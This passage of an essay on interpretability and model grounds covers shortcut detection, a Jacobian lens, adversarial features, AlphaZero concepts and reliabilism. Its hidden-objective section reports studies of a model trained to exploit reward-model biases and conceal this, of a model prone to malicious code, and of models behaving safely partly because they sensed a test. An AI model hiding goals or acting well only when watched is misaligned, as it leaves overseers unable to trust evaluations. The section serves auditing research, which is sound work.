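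Claude Opus 5.5 flagged drains, as well as electrode leads, text printed on the image and black borders. This avoided the main difficulty with behavioural tests, which is that someone has to suspect a cue before they can test for it.

After ordinary training, the classifier was right for 33.3% of patients in the worst of the four groups defined by lung condition and drain. Training on balanced data raised this to 56.0%, and several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded that. Each group had only 25 test patients, though, so one patient changes the accuracy by 4 percentage points, and 56% on a yes-or-no question is barely better than chance. The penalty reduced the classifier's reliance on the shortcut but did not make it good at detecting collapsed lungs in the hardest group.

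The search also relied on human labels more than it appears. To estimate the directions, the researchers used 600 images balanced by lung condition and drain, and they chose the settings by measuring accuracy on patients with known drain labels. A hospital facing an unknown shortcut would have neither the balanced images nor the labels. Once someone has thought of drains, a simpler method gives most of the benefit, since a single direction estimated from labelled examples already closed most of the gap to balanced training. The autoencoder was therefore useful mainly for suggesting what to look for.

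Sparse autoencoders have done worse than simpler methods elsewhere. In 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on a sparse autoencoder's features, and the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A reviewer who already knows which feature to test should start with a linear probe.

### Representations that a model can put into words

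Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid the need to guess a name for each internal feature. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, calculates how a small change in the activations h at one layer would affect the model's final activations, now and later in the text. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J, and turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

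scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h)).

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into next-token scores, norm rescales the activations, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point, though they may not appear in its answer.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the most likely answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

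The researchers tested whether the direction for "spider" simply contains some of the direction for "8" by comparing the effects of swapping the intermediate, "spider", and swapping the answer, "8". Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier in the network, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then its number of legs.

Researchers also found that a model can hold information it doesn't use for a given task. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model, it named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who read only the lens would have seen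 "Spanish" in all three tasks and might have concluded that the model relied on it each time.

Many of the decisions a reviewer needs to check resemble tasks that don't depend on these representations. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions at each position across a range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 failed almost completely on questions with an intermediate step, but did about as well as before at judging whether a text was positive or negative and at answering multiple-choice questions. If a model sorts job applications in a similarly automatic way, the words the lens shows may reveal little about the features it uses. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and these representations account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

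The model's performance on maths problems was less affected when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. This fits the view that writing out reasoning can replace work the model would otherwise have to do internally. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, but Anthropic ran the main experiments on its own models.

### Searching for a hidden objective

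A language model's shortcut can be a goal rather than a visible cue. Developers often train these models with a *reward model*, which scores their answers, and a model can learn to satisfy the reward model's biases instead of helping the user. In 2025, Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude to do this. The variant tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but Anthropic reports finding internal features for satisfying those biases.

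The company also ran this as a blind test, in which four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, didn't. This is good evidence that wider access helps, but it doesn't show how much the internals contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed.

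Gurnee and colleagues later tried the Jacobian lens on a model trained to write responses that fit the biases of reward models, and the words it listed included "reward" and "bias". For another model, prone to writing malicious code, the lens listed "secretly" and "trick". These tests were easier than the blind exercise because the researchers already knew what each model had learned to do, which makes a word like "bias" easier to notice in a long list.

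They also found internal representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" while models were taking safety tests. Removing these representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that hadn't appeared before. In those cases, the good behaviour had depended partly on signs that the situation was a test. A reviewer who saw only the test results would have had no reason to doubt them.

### How much of the computation the methods cover

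Anthropic says that circuit tracing captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. In 2025, it took a person several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. A loan application or a patient's record can run to thousands of words, and a reviewer would need results for many such documents.

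As with written reasoning, an incomplete account of a model's computation can show that the model uses a cue but not that it ignores one. If swapping "Texas" for "California" changes the answer, the model uses the state, even if nobody has traced the rest of the computation. But if a method finds no sign that an applicant's gender affects a decision, gender could still affect it by a route the method missed.

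Lee and colleagues argue that findings about a model's internals should count as evaluation only if they are falsifiable (a test could prove them wrong), reproducible (other runs and inputs give the same result) and predictive (they identify failures that nobody has yet seen). A label such as "chest drain" on an internal feature doesn't meet this standard by itself. But a reviewer could use it to predict that the classifier will find a collapsed lung in healthy patients who have a drain and miss it in untreated patients, who have no drain. If the classifier makes no more mistakes on these patients than on others, the label is wrong or the classifier doesn't rely on the feature.

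## Do a model's grounds have to be human-like?

A model's use of a feature no person would use isn't automatically a reason to reject the model. Features that people can't see may still predict the right answer, and people can learn to use some unfamiliar ones. Some philosophers even question whether a reviewer needs to know a model's grounds at all, either because they think measured accuracy is enough or because they think we don't ask as much of human experts.

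### Features that people can't see

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model go wrong. In a famous case, a network recognised a panda in an image, but labelled it a gibbon after a change too small for people to see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes alter features that really predict the label. Researchers had often treated the errors as flukes, due for instance to noise in the training data.

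They define these features for a task with two labels. Let y be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let a feature f give each picture x a number, scaled to average zero over all pictures. The feature is *useful* if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over all pictures. It is *robust* if it stays useful after the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

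Suppose the average of y · f(x) is 0.8 for ear shape, and an imperceptible change can lower it by at most 0.1. Ear shape is robust because the average stays at 0.7 or higher. A faint pattern with an average of 0.2 is also useful, but if an imperceptible change can lower it by 0.5, the average falls to −0.3 and the pattern tends to indicate the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards both features because it does not include such changes.

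Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network could learn from such fragile features alone:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled pictures.
2. For each picture, they chose a target class and changed the picture slightly to make the classifier give that class. A dog might still look like a dog to people while the classifier called it a cat.
3. They relabelled the picture with the target class, so the new label looked wrong to people.
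4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures only, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a version of ImageNet reduced to a few broad classes. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 (%) | Reduced ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
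| Changed pictures, random target class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Changed pictures, target class fixed by the true class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would get 10% right. In the last row, every dog in training has the label "cat", so a network that learned what dogs look like would call the test dogs cats and get them wrong. The network in that row got 43.7% right, so it must have used something that people don't see.

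We can state the argument from these results as follows:

1. A feature that predicts the right answer on new inputs is a proper basis for a prediction.
2. Some features do so even though people can't perceive them.
3. Therefore a model can have a proper basis for its predictions without having human-like grounds.

The experiment is good evidence for the second premise. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) reports the objection that the new classifier only copied what the first had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that only the fragile features could have carried that information to the new one.

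Not every adversarial example involves a predictive feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that don't "adversarial bugs", and Ilyas and colleagues had allowed that these might exist. So fooling a model with a tiny change doesn't show that the model uses a hidden but predictive feature.

Ilyas and colleagues also argue that as long as a model relies on features people can't perceive, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A developer who wants both has to change what the model learns. The researchers tried this by rebuilding the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by a network trained to resist small changes to pictures. Networks trained on the rebuilt pictures were harder to fool, but Buckner notes that they were also less accurate on ordinary pictures.

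### Real patterns and artefacts

Buckner asks whether these hidden features are patterns in the world or by-products of how networks process it. Some real patterns are invisible to us. For example, many animals have four kinds of colour receptor and can see contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people, who have only three, can't. But a feature may be an *artefact*, a regular pattern that arises when an instrument interacts with the world. A train's horn, for instance, seems to change pitch as it passes, and someone who didn't know why might think the horn itself had changed.

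Artefacts can be useful to people who understand them. Forecasters use the Doppler effect, which changes the train's pitch, to measure the speed of approaching weather. Buckner's other example is the overshoot that appears wherever a signal jumps when the signal is approximated by adding up smooth waves. On a heart recording, the overshoot can help someone time the phases of a beat, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake.

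Buckner suggests analysing the same data with many different methods to separate artefacts from real patterns. A feature that all the methods find is less likely to come from one network's design. Ilyas and colleagues found some evidence of this kind when they trained five types of network on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The types that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often, which suggests that different types of network tend to learn similar fragile features.

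Even when networks agree, they may all rely on a pattern that comes from how the data was collected. Networks of many designs could have learned the copyright tag on the horse photographs, for example. A reviewer therefore also needs pictures from another source.

This is also the main weakness of the argument's first premise. The "new inputs" in the experiment came from the same collections as the training pictures. A feature that predicts the label in those collections may fail on pictures from a different camera, and by definition an adversary can reverse a fragile feature with a tiny change. The experiment shows that such features are useful, but whether they are stable or permissible depends on where and why someone uses the model.

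### Grounds that people can learn

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for ideas that people don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

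They looked for concepts that would explain why AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the line it chose, and z⁻ₜ those for a worse line it had considered. The researchers looked for a direction v that

minimises ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the better line as in the worse line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most of them at zero. The researchers reversed the inequality for concepts that AlphaZero avoided.

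They then kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero mostly didn't know but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from AlphaZero's games didn't consistently describe them better than patterns from human games.

Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

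| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Calculated in the usual way, the standard error would be at least 0.3 for eight gains and two losses, all whole numbers, with a net gain of 11 puzzles. The gain could still be statistically significant, but much less clearly.

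The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves than usual. Testing them on AlphaZero concepts they hadn't studied would have helped show whether they had learned particular concepts or only this general habit. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

The study supports this argument:

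1. Grounds are human-like if a competent person would use them.
2. Competent people can learn new grounds, including some from machines.
3. Therefore grounds that aren't human-like now may become so, and their unfamiliarity is not a lasting objection to them.

Even if the second premise is true, it may apply to few of a model's features. The researchers selected concepts that another network could learn, and chess players can see everything on the board. Nobody has shown that a doctor could learn to see a pattern of tiny differences between pixels. A player who chose the same move as AlphaZero may have done so on different grounds. The researchers found it hard to say what some of the concepts were.

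One of the puzzles shows what was unfamiliar about AlphaZero's play. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. This exposes Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, White would be lost. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses, but doing so to prepare this sacrifice was surprising. AlphaZero's knowledge also overlaps with ours in other ways. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts.

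### Is measured reliability enough?

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have sometimes harmed patients by trusting a convincing theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

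Such cases are the basis for an argument that reviewers of medical models should care about accuracy instead of grounds:

1. Patients benefit from a correct diagnosis, whatever it rests on.
2. Trials can measure how often a model is correct without any account of its grounds.
3. In medicine, the results of good trials are often more certain than the theories meant to explain them.
4. Therefore doctors should use the model that does best in trials, even if nobody knows its grounds.

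Philosophers call the general view behind this *reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*, discuss what trust in medical AI should rest on, both epistemically and ethically. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to make diagnoses and predictions, and undervalue statistical methods. Insisting on a readable model can also mean missing more cases if it is less accurate. Among 10,000 people with a disease, a model that detects 85% of cases misses 500 more than one that detects 90%.

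A trial measures reliability only under conditions like those of the trial. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 95% of 10,000 patients, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points either way. If the model relies on a scanner mark that matches the diagnosis 95% of the time in the trial hospitals but 60% of the time in another hospital, it will correctly diagnose only 60% of the patients there. Testing another 100,000 patients in the original hospitals would narrow the margin of error without revealing the problem. The asthma rule likewise held only while hospitals kept sending patients with asthma to intensive care.

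A reliabilist can respond that drugs face the same problem. Regulators approve drugs for particular uses, and they could restrict a model to the tasks and settings covered by its trials, then keep checking its accuracy. This is a sensible policy, but the comparison with aspirin is imperfect because aspirin acts on the body, which works much the same way in every hospital. A model may depend on scanners, record-keeping and treatment habits, which differ between hospitals and can change suddenly. Deciding which of these changes call for a new trial is much easier if regulators know what the model uses.

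Trials should also test doctors and the model together, because doctors don't always follow its advice. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time by themselves, and whether they follow a model doesn't depend on whether it is right. If they follow a 92% accurate model in half of all cases, their accuracy is 86%. If they follow an 89% accurate model in 90% of cases because it gives reasons they find helpful, their accuracy is 88.1%. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make such teams more accurate. Explanations can also make people less accurate. People who saw the formula for apartment prices became worse at correcting an absurd estimate. A trial could measure either effect, so a reliabilist can accept explanations that improve results even if they aren't faithful.

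### A double standard?

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly all said no.

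John Zerilli and colleagues drew on this kind of evidence in 2019 to argue that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard of transparency. The argument runs:

1. People often can't report accurately what their judgements rest on.
2. We still let doctors, judges and loan officers make important decisions.
3. There is no relevant difference that would justify asking more of a machine.
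4. Therefore requiring a faithful account of a machine's grounds, but not of a person's, is a double standard.

A common reply rejects the third premise. People have similar senses and upbringings, so we can foresee many of one another's failures even when we can't explain our own decisions. For example, we know that a tired doctor may overlook something faint. Buckner describes the philosopher W. V. Quine's related idea that evolution shaped which features seem natural to us, because tracking them helped our ancestors survive. There is also some evidence that we understand people better than machines. The participants who predicted economic choices were more accurate about other people than about GPT-4o, and people's errors in recognising objects are more like other people's errors than like a network's.

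But a shared background didn't help the shoppers recognise that position had affected their own choices. It can also hide a failing that everyone shares, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is agreeable. So this reply is a reason for extra caution about machines, but it doesn't justify confidence in people.

Scale is a better reason to treat models and people differently. One loan officer's odd habit affects that officer's customers, while a fault in a model used by a thousand branches affects customers at all of them. Models are also much easier to test than people. Nisbett and Wilson drew their evidence from the positions of the items shoppers chose, rather than from their explanations. An experimenter can run the same kind of test on a model thousands of times, changing one feature at a time, without earlier trials affecting later ones. Asking more of machines is reasonable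 when the evidence is so much easier to get. This difference may also be a reason to test human decisions more often.

### When a different method is still a competent one

People can be too quick to credit a machine with human abilities, but they can also underestimate a machine by judging it against people. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes two ways this happens with language models.

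They call the first *auxiliary oversight*, which means concluding that a model lacks an ability when something else caused it to fail. In one experiment on sentences with several nested clauses, people matched verbs to their subjects better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

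Limits on computation can have a similar effect. Millière and Rathkopf tested an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but needed larger jars because the "___ were too big". After a few rounds of processing, the model rated "jars" the better fit for the gap, but after more rounds it rated "glow sticks" better, which is correct. This is a single example, but it shows why a reviewer should vary the test conditions before deciding that a model can't do a task.

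The other error is *mechanistic chauvinism*, denying that a model is competent because it doesn't use a human method. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a language model can add if it has learned a procedure that adds any two numbers correctly, even if the procedure differs from ours. They judge a method by whether it is robust and general. GPT-4's letter counting fails this test, because it was far less accurate when the right answer was 29 than when it was 30. Its method would be just as bad if people used it, because it breaks down on ordinary cases.

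They consider the objection that human thought seems the natural standard, since language models learn from human writing and people are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language. They reply that human thought is a good place to start looking for abilities, but that a model can have them without thinking like a person. This seems right for competence, but a reviewer has to judge more than competence. For example, a robust and general method of predicting loan defaults would still be unacceptable if it used ethnicity.

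### Three standards for three decisions

A reviewer could require a model's grounds to be human-like, legitimate for the task, or stable under the changes expected in use. Human-likeness is the right standard if the purpose is to reproduce human judgement, for example when psychologists use a network as a model of human vision. For most other purposes, it is indirect evidence that the grounds are legitimate or stable. People have long experience of how human-like grounds fail and whether they are fair, so a reviewer who finds that a model relies on them has less left to check. The table compares the three standards for three decisions.

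| Decision | Human-like? | Legitimate? | Stable? | Must the reviewer know the grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Not required | Required, but a real sign of the disease normally qualifies | The main concern | Usually, unless conditions are fixed and errors soon come to light |
| Loan refusal | Not required, and human habits may be unfair | The main concern | Required for accurate lending | Yes |
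| Chess move | Not required | Any move within the rules is allowed | Required against opponents who look for weaknesses | Not to win, but to learn from the move |

If a model detected a disease from a sign in a scan that no specialist could see, rejecting the model for that reason would harm patients. But the reviewer needs to know whether the sign comes from the patient or the scanner. The reviewer can test this without identifying the sign, by scanning the same patients on two machines and comparing the model's answers. This only tests a change of scanner, though. Knowing the model's grounds helps the reviewer think of other changes to test, such as a new treatment that alters how the disease looks. A hospital that uses the model on one type of scanner and learns within days whether each diagnosis was right may only need to monitor accuracy and stop using the model if accuracy falls.

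Even perfect accuracy wouldn't be enough to justify a loan refusal, because the model's grounds also matter. Suppose people who apply at three in the morning default more often, and a model uses the time of the application. Few loan officers would think of this, so the feature isn't human-like, but it isn't necessarily unfair. It might be a sign of careless borrowing, or it might penalise people who work night shifts. The lender, the regulator and the applicant can argue about this only if they know that the model uses the time. A stable feature may also stand in for one that the law forbids, as a postcode can for ethnicity. Applicants who don't know the grounds can't correct a mistake in the data or challenge the decision, which is why European law requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied.

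In chess, the rules define success and don't change between games, so someone who only wants to win can judge AlphaZero by its results. Its grounds would matter to them only if opponents could steer it into positions it misjudges, and testers could look for such positions by playing against it. A grandmaster who wants to use its ideas also needs to know its grounds. A player who copied the queen sacrifice without realising that it depends on the pawn on h6 might try it with the pawn still on its starting square, and lose.
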